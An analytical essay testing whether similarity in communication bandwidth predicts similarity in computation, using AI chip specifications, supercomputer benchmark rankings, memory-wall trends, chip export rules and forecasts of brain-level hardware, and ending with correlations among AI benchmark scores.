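The table gives the makers' published figures for nine AI chips and one older general-purpose processor, Intel's Xeon E5-2670. Machine balance is a chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, which is the number of operations it can perform for each byte it reads or writes. The AI chips' speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic and exclude the doubled speeds that some makers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. The Xeon has no fast 16-bit mode, so its speed is for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's figures for Rubin are preliminary.

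| Chip | Year available | Peak speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (10^12 bytes/s) | Machine balance (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E5-2670 | 2012 | 0.33 | 0.051 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 5.3 | 247 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
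| Google Trillium | 2024 | 918 | 1.64 | 560 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7.4 | 313 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

Five pairs of AI chips have memory bandwidths within a factor of 1.5 of each other:

| Pair | Gap in bandwidth | Gap in speed |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and Ironwood | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| H200 and MI300X | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
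| A100 and Trillium | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |
| MI300X and Ironwood | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| H100 and H200 | 1.4 times | None |

The similarity argument does well here. Among pairs matched on bandwidth, the median gap in speed is a factor of 1.3, and no pair differs by more than a factor of three. For two of the nine chips picked without regard to bandwidth, the median gap would be a factor of 2.7, so similar bandwidth is some evidence of similar speed.

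The choice between the similarity argument and the fixed-ratio estimate depends on whether b is nearer 0 or 1, and the chips provide some evidence on this. In logarithms, the correlation between bandwidth and speed across the nine chips is about 0.92, and b is about 1.0, so a chip with ten times the bandwidth typically has about ten times the speed. If brains followed the same pattern, the fixed-ratio estimate would be the better guess.

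But much of this correlation comes from progress over time. Rubin beats the V100 on both dimensions because Nvidia built it nine years later, so we can infer little from that pair about how two chips of the same age compare. Among the four chips that became available between 2022 and 2024, the correlation is about 0.7 and b is only about 0.2, so doubling the bandwidth goes with about 15 per cent more speed. Trillium, for example, has half the H100's bandwidth and 93 per cent of its speed. Four chips are too few for a reliable estimate, but for machines of similar age b may well be closer to Christiano's rule than to the fixed ratio.

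The V100 performs 21 times as many operations per byte as the Xeon. This seems consistent with Christiano's remark that traditional CPUs did less computation for each unit of communication, but most of the difference comes from the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 performs about 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 17 operations per byte, which is less than three times the Xeon's figure.

The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s depends heavily on the choice of chip. Multiplying the brain's estimated 10^11 bytes per second by the Xeon's balance gives 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while using Trillium's balance gives 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 86 times more.

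### Three rankings of supercomputers

A chip's peak speed is what it could reach with no delays. For supercomputers, we can compare measured performance. The TOP500 ranks them by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. The score depends mainly on arithmetic speed. A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), uses equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. The machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory bandwidth largely determines the score. HPCG is therefore in effect a measure of communication, although its scores, like HPL's, are given in FLOP/s.

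The HPL and HPCG scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), which lists the ten machines with the highest HPCG scores. The last column comes from Graph500's June 2025 list, which ranks computers by TEPS.

| Machine | HPL (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL | Graph search (10^12 TEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% | |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% | |
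| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% | 30 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% | 69 |
| HPC7 | 572 | 5.9 | 1.0% | |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% | 204 |
| Alps | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% | |
| LUMI | 380 | 4.6 | 1.2% | |
| Leonardo | 241 | 3.1 | 1.3% | |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% | |

Fifteen pairs of these machines have HPCG scores within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Their HPL scores differ by a median factor of 1.8 and by at most 7.5, between Aurora and CHIE-4. The similarity argument therefore holds for all fifteen pairs under the working definition of "comparable", which is within a factor of ten. The correlation between the logarithms of the two scores is about 0.79, and b is about 0.95, close to the value for the chips.

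The fixed-ratio estimate works best when the two machines share a design. Eni's HPC7 uses the same processors and network as El Capitan but is about a third of the size. Applying the ratio of HPC7's two scores to El Capitan's HPCG score gives an HPL estimate that is 8 per cent too low. LUMI and Frontier also share a design, and the same calculation puts Frontier's HPL score 14 per cent too low. The similarity argument doesn't apply to either pair, because the larger machine communicates much faster.

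Both rules fail for Fugaku, in Japan. Its HPCG score is within 9 per cent of El Capitan's, but El Capitan's HPL score is four times Fugaku's. Fujitsu gave Fugaku's processors memory that is unusually fast for the amount of arithmetic they do. Each can perform about three double-precision operations per byte of memory traffic, whereas the graphics processors in Frontier can perform up to 29.

You couldn't have predicted this from the type of processor. Neither Fugaku nor LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the ranking, has graphics processors, yet LineShine's HPCG score is the usual 1 per cent of its HPL score. In a test that allows shorter number formats, LineShine scores only 3.6 times as high as on HPL and falls to fourth place, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of low-precision accelerators. So two machines that match in 64-bit arithmetic may differ even in arithmetic at other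 precisions.

Graph search scores agree with HPL scores much less well. Among the three machines with scores on all the tests, Frontier is first on HPL, Aurora second and Fugaku third. The order is reversed on graph searches, where Fugaku follows links seven times as fast as Frontier.

The failure is worse with Sequoia, which led the TEPS ranking in 2014. Frontier's HPL score is almost 80 times Sequoia's, but it follows links only about 1.3 times as fast. Judging by TEPS alone, the similarity argument would treat the two machines as about equal. AI Impacts relied on a steady ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s across eight supercomputers, but Frontier's ratio is almost 90 times lower than the median of those eight. Using Frontier's ratio would raise the group's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by the same factor.

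Some of this disagreement probably comes from software. RIKEN (2021), the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, reported a score of 103 × 10^12 TEPS using the entire machine. By June 2025 Fugaku's score had almost doubled on the same hardware, using slightly fewer of its nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). Frontier and Aurora both ran programs derived from Fugaku's, and programs written specifically for their graphics processors might score much higher.

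A later result supports this explanation. NVIDIA reported 410 × 10^12 TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100s, about 14 times Frontier's score. The cluster's peak double-precision speed is about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, almost the same as Fugaku's. Its TEPS score is twice Fugaku's, so the two measures agree fairly well in this comparison.

The size of the test also matters. In the 2025 list, a single computer at Hunan University with 64 processor cores scored 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS. Tianhe-2, once the world's fastest supercomputer, scored 2.1 × 10^12 with 196,608 cores, about 3,000 times as many. The scores are similar partly because the Hunan computer searched a graph with about a thousandth as many points, which made it much easier to keep the data close to the processor.

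### How the balance drifts

Machine balance also changes over time, because arithmetic has improved faster than communication. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware and found that every two years, peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by a factor of 1.6, and interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the links between chips) by a factor of 1.4. Over the whole period, peak FLOP/s rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth about 30-fold.

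The number of operations per byte of memory bandwidth grows every two years by the ratio of the growth rates, 3/1.6, or about 1.9. Over ten years that comes to (3/1.6)^5, or about 23. For interconnect bandwidth, the ten-year factor is (3/1.4)^5, or about 45.

This limits how old a reference machine can be. Suppose two computers have the same memory bandwidth and both follow the trend for their year. If one was built a little more than seven years after the other, it is ten times faster at arithmetic and the two are no longer comparable. For interconnect bandwidth, the limit is six years. The similarity argument doesn't account for when the machines were built. For a brain, it isn't clear what date to use, because evolution didn't follow the trend in chips.

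Gholami and colleagues trace predictions of this divergence to John Ousterhout in 1990 and to William Wulf and Sally McKee, who named the problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Wulf and McKee supposed that a processor finds 80 per cent of its data in a small, fast store called a cache and fetches the other 20 per cent from main memory. If that fetching takes more than about five processor cycles, memory alone limits the computer's speed, and a faster processor makes no difference. Processor and memory speeds were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them would also grow exponentially.

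The gap kept growing partly because it suited the chips' main customers. Gholami and colleagues say designers of AI chips aimed for the highest peak speed, often by removing parts of the cache to make room for more arithmetic circuits. Memory bandwidth is also still hard to improve. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a survey of where AI hardware is heading, calls the memory wall a "perennial challenge" and says that limits on power, heat and physical size often force trade-offs.

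The drift is less regular than a single growth rate suggests. At the rate Gholami and colleagues found, the balance would have grown about 12-fold in the eight years between the V100 and the B200. In 16-bit arithmetic it only doubled, from 139 to 281 operations per byte. Rubin has nearly three times the B200's bandwidth but less than twice its 16-bit speed, so its balance is lower than the H100's.

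The difference comes mostly from number formats. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in computing capability, and makers have since adopted even shorter formats. The B200 can perform about 9 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or about 1,100 per byte moved. That is eight times the V100's 16-bit balance and much closer to the trend. But a byte holds four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so the operations per number moved have only doubled.

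If most of the drift comes from using numbers with fewer bits, the age of the reference machine matters less as long as you keep to one number format. But nobody knows which format to use for comparison with a brain. Choosing between the B200's 16-bit and 4-bit speeds changes the fixed-ratio estimate by a factor of four, apart from any uncertainty about neurons.

The slow growth of communication bandwidth also affects attempts to simulate brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, rather than processing power.

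### Chips that match by design

Sometimes two chips match on one dimension because the law gave their maker a reason to change the other. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that passed two thresholds together:

- at least 600 gigabytes per second of communication with other chips
- a processing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of its numbers in bits

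The A100 reached both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992, and an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was well above both. Nvidia needed to get below only one threshold, so the H800, which it made for Chinese customers, matched the H100 in speed for AI work and in memory bandwidth but had less than half its interconnect bandwidth.

In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect threshold and required a licence for any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800. Chips with lower scores also needed one if they had a score of at least 2,400 and a performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a score of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2.

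| Chip | Speed (10^12 FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (10^12 bytes/s) | Interconnect (10^9 bytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |

The H20 has the same interconnect bandwidth as the H100 and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. If you knew only that, the similarity argument would give a median estimate of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the H20's speed, which is almost seven times too high. This gap is wider than in any of the five pairs of ordinary AI chips, but still within a factor of ten. Adding the H20 to the four chips from 2022 to 2024 lowers the correlation between bandwidth and speed from about 0.7 to roughly zero.

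These cases meet the second step of Christiano's argument only if you don't know their history. If you learned that a maker had designed a chip to get below a limit on arithmetic, you would no longer expect its arithmetic to match. A close match in communication might even make you suspicious, because a maker that has to reduce the chip's arithmetic has good reason to keep everything else.

The H20 can still be the better chip for some jobs. Gholami and colleagues note that a designer can give up peak speed to get a better ratio of computation to bandwidth, and the H20's ratio is 37 operations per byte. Under the roofline model, in which either arithmetic or bandwidth limits a program's speed, the H20 is faster than the H100 for any program that performs fewer than about 44 operations per byte. Running a large language model for one user at a time usually takes far fewer operations per byte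 than that.

Regulators also found that limiting a chip's processing performance did not limit its memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. It later allowed some sales. Under a January 2026 rule, a chip can get a case-by-case review only if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits.

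### How selection changes the correlation

The correlation you find between two measures depends on which computers you compare, and someone has usually already selected them. Nvidia's export chips are an extreme case of this.

The TOP500, for example, only lists machines above a minimum HPL score, which was 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the November 2026 list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The ten machines in the table above are a much narrower group. Only two of their 45 pairs differ by more than a factor of ten in HPL, so almost any two have comparable HPL scores whether or not their HPCG scores match. Matching on HPCG reduces the median HPL gap from a factor of 2.8 to 1.8, which is a real improvement but much less impressive than being right fifteen times out of fifteen.

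Selecting a narrower range of HPL scores weakens the correlation further. Four machines in the table score between 340 and 575 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPL. Tom's Hardware reports that Hanggang, a new South Korean machine, also falls in this range, with 343 on HPL and 4.3 on HPCG. Among these five, the correlation drops from 0.79 to about 0.28, because the machines are so close on HPL that the remaining differences in HPCG mostly reflect their designs, especially Fugaku's.

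Whether this harms a forecast of computation from communication depends on which of the two you select by. Selecting machines by communication lowers the correlation but doesn't change the prediction for the machines you keep, because you have only removed machines at other levels of communication. Selecting by computation removes machines for which the prediction would have been badly wrong. The TOP500 selects this way, so a computer with excellent memory bandwidth and very slow arithmetic never appears on it, and bandwidth looks like a better guide to arithmetic than it is.

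A fixed budget can go further and reverse the correlation. To see how, write the logarithms of a machine's communication and computation as

- log B = g + t
- log C = g − t

where g is the machine's overall size and t is its tilt towards communication. A bigger budget or better technology raises g, and so raises both. Moving resources from arithmetic to bandwidth raises t, which helps one and harms the other. If g and t are independent, with spreads G and T, then

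correlation = (G² − T²)/(G² + T²)

Suppose the tilt has a spread of 0.3, or about a factor of two either way. If size has a spread of 1, or a factor of ten either way, the correlation is 0.83. If size has the same spread as the tilt, the correlation is 0. If you compare machines with nearly the same budget and technology, so that the spread in size is 0.1, the correlation is −0.8.

In this model both dimensions have the same spread, so b equals the correlation. As before, the sign of the correlation doesn't affect the median when two machines communicate equally fast. If both were built on the same budget, and the same share of it was spent on communication, then the same amount was left for computation.

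The sign of b matters when one machine is behind, as the brain is behind the V100 on Christiano's figures. If b is 0.83, the V100's tenfold lead in short-distance communication lowers the median for the brain to about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If b is −0.8, the same lead raises the median to about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, because a machine that devoted fewer resources to communication presumably had more left for arithmetic. The negative value makes sense only if the brain and the V100 had similar resources to divide. They differ 15-fold in power and by a factor of thousands in memory, so a positive value is easier to defend.

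To compare real computers at equal electrical power, we can divide each machine's HPL and HPCG scores by the megawatts it draws. Tom's Hardware reports these power figures for the largest machines.

| Machine | Power (megawatts) | HPL per megawatt (10^15 FLOP/s) | HPCG per megawatt (10^15 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 29.7 | 61 | 0.59 |
| Frontier | 24.6 | 55 | 0.57 |
| LineShine | 42.2 | 52 | 0.52 |
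| Aurora | 38.7 | 26 | 0.15 |

The machines rank in the same order on both measures, so the trade-off doesn't dominate here even with power held fixed. El Capitan gets more arithmetic and more memory-bound work from each megawatt than Aurora does. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's suggestion that an engineer's skill raises several dimensions together, although the table has only four machines and HPE built three of them.

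Fugaku shows the trade-off more clearly. It draws about 30 megawatts, nearly the same as El Capitan. Per megawatt, it achieves about nine-tenths of El Capitan's HPCG score but only a quarter of its HPL score. Fugaku is several years older, so some of its shortfall in arithmetic is due to age rather than a choice to favour memory.

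## What has the argument added to forecasts of brain-level hardware?

In 2015 AI Impacts used communication alone to forecast when hardware as powerful as the brain would be cheap enough to compete with human workers. The forecast relied on communication being a bottleneck, the resource that most limits performance, in both brains and large computers. If it is, a computer that matches the brain's TEPS has met the hardest hardware requirement, whatever its FLOP/s. AI Impacts didn't convert TEPS into FLOP/s, so the unsteady ratio between them doesn't affect the forecast.

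AI Impacts also started from communication because custom chips can make one kind of arithmetic much faster, so a forecast based on the FLOP/s of general-purpose computers might put the date too late. The group expected custom hardware to help communication much less, though it hadn't investigated the question.

### The 2015 forecast

The calculation has five steps:

1. The brain performs 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS (billions of TEPS), according to the group's estimate from synapses and firing rates.
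2. In 2015, an hour of computing cost about $0.26 per GTEPS.
3. Matching the brain therefore cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.
4. TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years.
5. The cost reaches $100 an hour, roughly the pay of a well-paid person, after 4 × log10(cost/100) years.

The formula gives 6.7 years from the lower cost and 12.9 from the higher one. AI Impacts gave the range as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

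The lower starting cost was already within the range that organisations paid for supercomputers, which AI Impacts estimated at $2,000 to $40,000 an hour with the cost spread over three years. It was very high for an hour of labour, although AI Impacts estimated that the highest-paid chief executives made at least $12,000 an hour.

In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) called the growth rate a "fairly wild guess" and compared her result with older estimates of the brain's computation. On Moravec's figures, hardware equivalent to a brain already cost less than $100 an hour, and on Kurzweil's it would fall to that price in about four years. The estimate based on communication therefore gave a later date than either. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had estimated the hardware needed for a more demanding goal, emulating a brain, and their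 figures implied dates up to about thirty years after Kurzweil's.

### What happened to the price

According to NVIDIA, its run on 8,192 H100s scored 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS and took first place in the November 2025 Graph500 ranking. Fugaku had led until then, and RIKEN (2025) reported in June that it had come first for the eleventh time in a row. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) lists Fugaku second, which fits NVIDIA's account. The new record is about 17 times Sequoia's 2014 score.

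Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 GTEPS, so matching the brain would take between 360 and 12,800 of them. Rental prices vary with the provider and the contract, so the table gives the cost at three assumed prices.

| Assumed rent per H100 (per hour) | Cost per GTEPS (per hour) | Cost of matching the brain (per hour) | Fall in price since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.02 | $360 to $12,800 | 13-fold |
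| $2 | $0.04 | $720 to $25,600 | 6.5-fold |
| $4 | $0.08 | $1,400 to $51,100 | 3.3-fold |

AI Impacts' growth rate implies a much larger fall in prices, about 420-fold over the ten and a half years between Grace's post and the record. Matching the brain should then have cost between $11 and $400 an hour, which would require an H100 to rent for about three cents an hour. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so its electricity alone would cost about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

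The forecast range runs to 2029, but its earliest date has passed without the forecast coming true. Even if the brain performs only 18,000 GTEPS, matching it for $100 an hour would require renting H100s at 28 cents an hour. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the price per GTEPS has fallen tenfold every 13 years. If that continued, matching the brain would cost $100 an hour in about 2037 on the lowest estimate of its TEPS and about 2057 on the highest.

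The memory wall is a likely explanation. AI Impacts' guess of tenfold growth every four years is close to the rate that Gholami and colleagues found for the peak arithmetic speed of servers. At the rate they found for interconnect bandwidth, a tenfold rise takes nearly 14 years. Their figures are for performance, not performance per dollar, so the comparison is loose, but the guess would have suited arithmetic much better than communication.

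### How good a price guide the record is

A rental price includes the owner's profit, while AI Impacts calculated the hourly cost of several supercomputers mainly from what they cost to build. We can do the same for Sequoia and Fugaku. Sequoia cost roughly $250 million, or about $9,500 an hour over three years, which is $0.40 per GTEPS. Carlsmith gives about $1 billion for Fugaku, including related technology development. That is $38,000 an hour, or $0.19 per GTEPS at its 2025 score. The price per GTEPS roughly halved between a machine from 2012 and one from 2020, so the forecast still fails when we use purchase costs instead of rental prices.

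NVIDIA claims that its run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry in the top ten, but it gives neither the prices nor the name of the other machine.

Software greatly affects the price per GTEPS, even on the same chip. In Graph500's June 2025 list, NVIDIA's Eos cluster scored about 94 GTEPS per H100 node. A cluster in the Dallas data centre that later hosted the record run scored 248 with different code, and the record run reached about 400. NVIDIA says its engineers had rewritten the software so that GPUs could send messages to one another without going through the CPUs. At a fixed rental price for H100s, each GTEPS would therefore cost about four times as much at Eos's score as at the record score. More improvements of this kind could make communication cheaper without new hardware.

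The record run is a better guide to brain-level hardware than small machines, although these look far more power-efficient than clusters. According to Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks computers by TEPS per watt, the single computer at Hunan University drew only 83 watts. Ten of these would match the lowest estimate for the brain and use less power than two H100s. But the Hunan computer's graph had only about 67 million points, while the brain has about 10^11 neurons and the record run's graph had 2.2 trillion points.

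Even that graph had only 35 trillion links, compared with 180 to 320 trillion synapses in the brain. Storing the extra links takes memory, which a price per TEPS doesn't include. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the 360 chips at the bottom of the range hold about 29 terabytes. One byte for each of 180 trillion synapses would take 180 terabytes, or 2,250 chips. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $4,500 an hour, more than six times the price for TEPS alone. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that ran into this problem. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store every synapse's strength, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead.

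The record is also a poor guide to the total amount of communication that money could buy, because the owners of the biggest clusters have no need to enter. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies are taking most of the best chips and that few new machines are joining the TOP500. The two largest AI data centres it names have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, roughly 260 times as many as the record run used. This limitation matters less for estimating a price per TEPS, unless larger clusters are much more or less efficient.

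### Weighing the argument against direct evidence

AI Impacts didn't need the similarity argument because it forecast only the price of brain-level communication. Anyone estimating the brain's FLOP/s has to decide how much weight to give the argument relative to evidence about neurons.

Carlsmith gave the argument almost no weight. His best-guess median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for running one type of brain model, which he chose because it best fits his evidence from the mechanistic method. Leaving out the communication estimates would hardly have changed his answer.

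Suppose you want to give the argument more weight than he did. You have two estimates of the logarithm of the brain's FLOP/s:

- x1 = 14 from the V100 comparison, with a spread s1 = 1.5
- x2 = 15 from Carlsmith's median, with a spread s2 = 1

The first spread is close to the 1.43 that the normal model, with a correlation of 0.7, gave after a match in communication. The second puts about 95 per cent of the probability between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith finds plausible. He is less certain than this about the upper end, since he says only that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10 per cent.

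If the errors in the two estimates are independent, each should count in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its spread. The argument's share is

w = (1/s1²)/(1/s1² + 1/s2²) = 0.44/1.44, or about 0.31

The combined estimate, in log10 FLOP/s, is 0.31 × 14 + 0.69 × 15 = 14.7, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Its spread is 1/√1.44, or about 0.83. The argument has halved Carlsmith's median and slightly narrowed the uncertainty.

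The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The estimate from direct evidence is always 10^15 with a spread of 1.

| Reference machine | Estimate from the argument (FLOP/s) | Its spread | Correlation between the errors | Combined median (FLOP/s) | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 10^14 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 × 10^14 | 0.83 |
| V100 | 10^14 | 3 | 0 | 8 × 10^14 | 0.95 |
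| V100 | 10^14 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 × 10^14 | 0.98 |
| Laptop (invented figures) | 10^12 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 0.83 |
| Sequoia | 2 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.83 |

Direct evidence greatly reduces the error from a badly chosen reference machine. The laptop and Sequoia gave medians 20,000 times apart, but combining each with Carlsmith's estimate reduces the gap to a factor of about 21. That gap is still uncomfortably large, and it comes entirely from the choice of machine. A spread of 3 is also easier to defend than 1.5 when one of the two computers is a brain, and with that spread the argument barely changes the median.

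AI Impacts describes its TEPS estimate as a "relatively independent complement" to estimates of the brain's computation. The methods differ but share some inputs. Christiano and Carlsmith both need to know how often neurons fire, so a mistake about the firing rate could lower both of their estimates. If neurons fire ten times as often as they thought, Carlsmith's count of spikes crossing synapses is ten times too low. The brain's short-distance communication would also reach the V100's, which removes a reason to put the brain below 10^14 FLOP/s.

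The estimates also have some contributors in common. Christiano helped with Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith warns that his way of finding experts may have favoured those who expect lower requirements.

If c is the correlation between the errors, the argument's share becomes

w = (s2² − c·s1·s2)/(s1² + s2² − 2c·s1·s2)

With c = 0.5, the share drops from 0.31 to 0.14, and the combined spread is almost the same as Carlsmith's alone. At c = 2/3 the share is zero, and the argument adds nothing. Above that the share is negative, so the low V100 figure pushes the combined estimate above 10^15. This is reasonable because, if the two estimates share most of their errors and the less reliable one is much lower, a shared error has probably pulled both down.

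A more basic problem is that the estimates may be of different quantities. Christiano's argument concerns how much the brain computes, while Carlsmith's median is for the computation needed to run a model of it. If the model uses more computation than the brain does, 10^14 and 10^15 could both be right, and their average would be a worse estimate of either quantity.

Christiano's second step assumes that you can't compare the computers on any other dimension, so the argument works best as a starting guess, before you look at neurons. The formula for independent errors is consistent with this use, because its weights are the same as those for updating a starting guess on new evidence. Starting from the V100, updating on Carlsmith's evidence and then using the V100 again as a separate reason to lower the result would wrongly count it twice.

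### Hardware without software

You couldn't predict when a computer could do what a brain does from even a perfect estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because the computer also needs the right software. Grace therefore made her forecast conditional on the hardware being enough. If it is, she wrote, human-level AI should be replacing well-paid people once the hardware costs $100 an hour.

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew of this objection. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes, Moravec answered that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". If he is right, researchers will develop the software fairly soon after they have powerful enough machines, so the date of the hardware is a reasonable guide to the date of the AI. Carlsmith agrees that more FLOP/s have been a key contributor to recent progress, but this doesn't establish that a machine that only matches a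 brain is powerful enough.

Carlsmith makes the objection more specific. Developers create modern AI software by training it, and training takes far more computation than using the result. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 10^10 operations for each image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A V100 at full speed could classify 10,000 images a second but would need more than a day to train the program. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained by playing about five million games against itself.

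By the same arithmetic, a system the size of a brain needs much more computation. Suppose it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from a billion seconds of experience, or about 32 years. Simply running it for that long takes 10^24 operations. A computer that just matches the brain would need 32 years to finish, so a developer who wants the result in four months needs about a hundred such computers. If learning requires more experience than a person gets, the number of computers rises in proportion.

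Carlsmith responds by including training in the forecast. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so an estimate of what training requires is also a partial estimate of how hard the software is to create. He also recommends a framework from AI Impacts in which many combinations of hardware and software give the same performance, so matching the brain's hardware is only one option. Developers could make up for software worse than the brain's by using more hardware, or use less hardware if their software were better.

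Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this approach in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Carlsmith wrote his report partly to give her an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Her median estimate for running a transformative system was 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times his figure, because she expected AI systems to be less efficient than the brain. She then used her estimate to work out how much computation training would take and when someone could afford it.

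The similarity argument could affect such a forecast only through its first input, the FLOP/s needed to run the system. If the amount of experience is held fixed, halving that number halves the computation needed for training. Epoch AI, a research company, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to ITPro. If the computation available for training grew at that rate, lowering Carlsmith's median from 10^15 to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s would bring the forecast date forward by about nine months. A tenfold reduction would bring it forward by two and a half years. Uncertainty about how much experience the system needs could easily shift the date by more.

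Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have had less need to compare AI systems with the brain, because they can measure the systems directly. Many extrapolate from the length or difficulty of the tasks that the systems can complete. For hardware, Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data centres and expresses their computing power in H100s, which have published specifications. A brain estimate is still useful for abilities that no AI system has shown, since there is no record of progress to extrapolate from. Forecasters can at least compare today's hardware with the computation the brain uses to do the same thing.

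## Does the reasoning hold for AI models known by one score?

When a company releases an AI model, outsiders may at first know its score on only one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If two models get the same score and you have no other way to tell them apart, the similarity argument implies that your median guess should be that their scores on any other benchmark would be comparable. "Comparable" here means within five percentage points, because a factor of ten is too loose for percentages.

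As with computers, knowing that two AI models match on one benchmark helps predict how close they are on another only if scores on the two benchmarks are correlated. There are now enough models to measure that correlation.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Many of these studies use principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and the second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If the first component captured all the variation, you could work out all of a model's scores from any one of them.

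*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 language models on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores was roughly an average of all eight. Within each family of models, it rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. It therefore resembles the overall size of a computer.

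Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying data captured about half the variance. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps towards a goal, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

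Two papers found a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to scores from 156 models and found that one factor was enough. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though only 19 models had complete scores on the five main ones.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor | What the second factor captures |
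|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Reasoning, mainly in mathematics and coding |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% | Strength at agentic tasks, weakness at vision and mathematics |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second factor needed |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Simple coding and school mathematics against harder mathematics and science |

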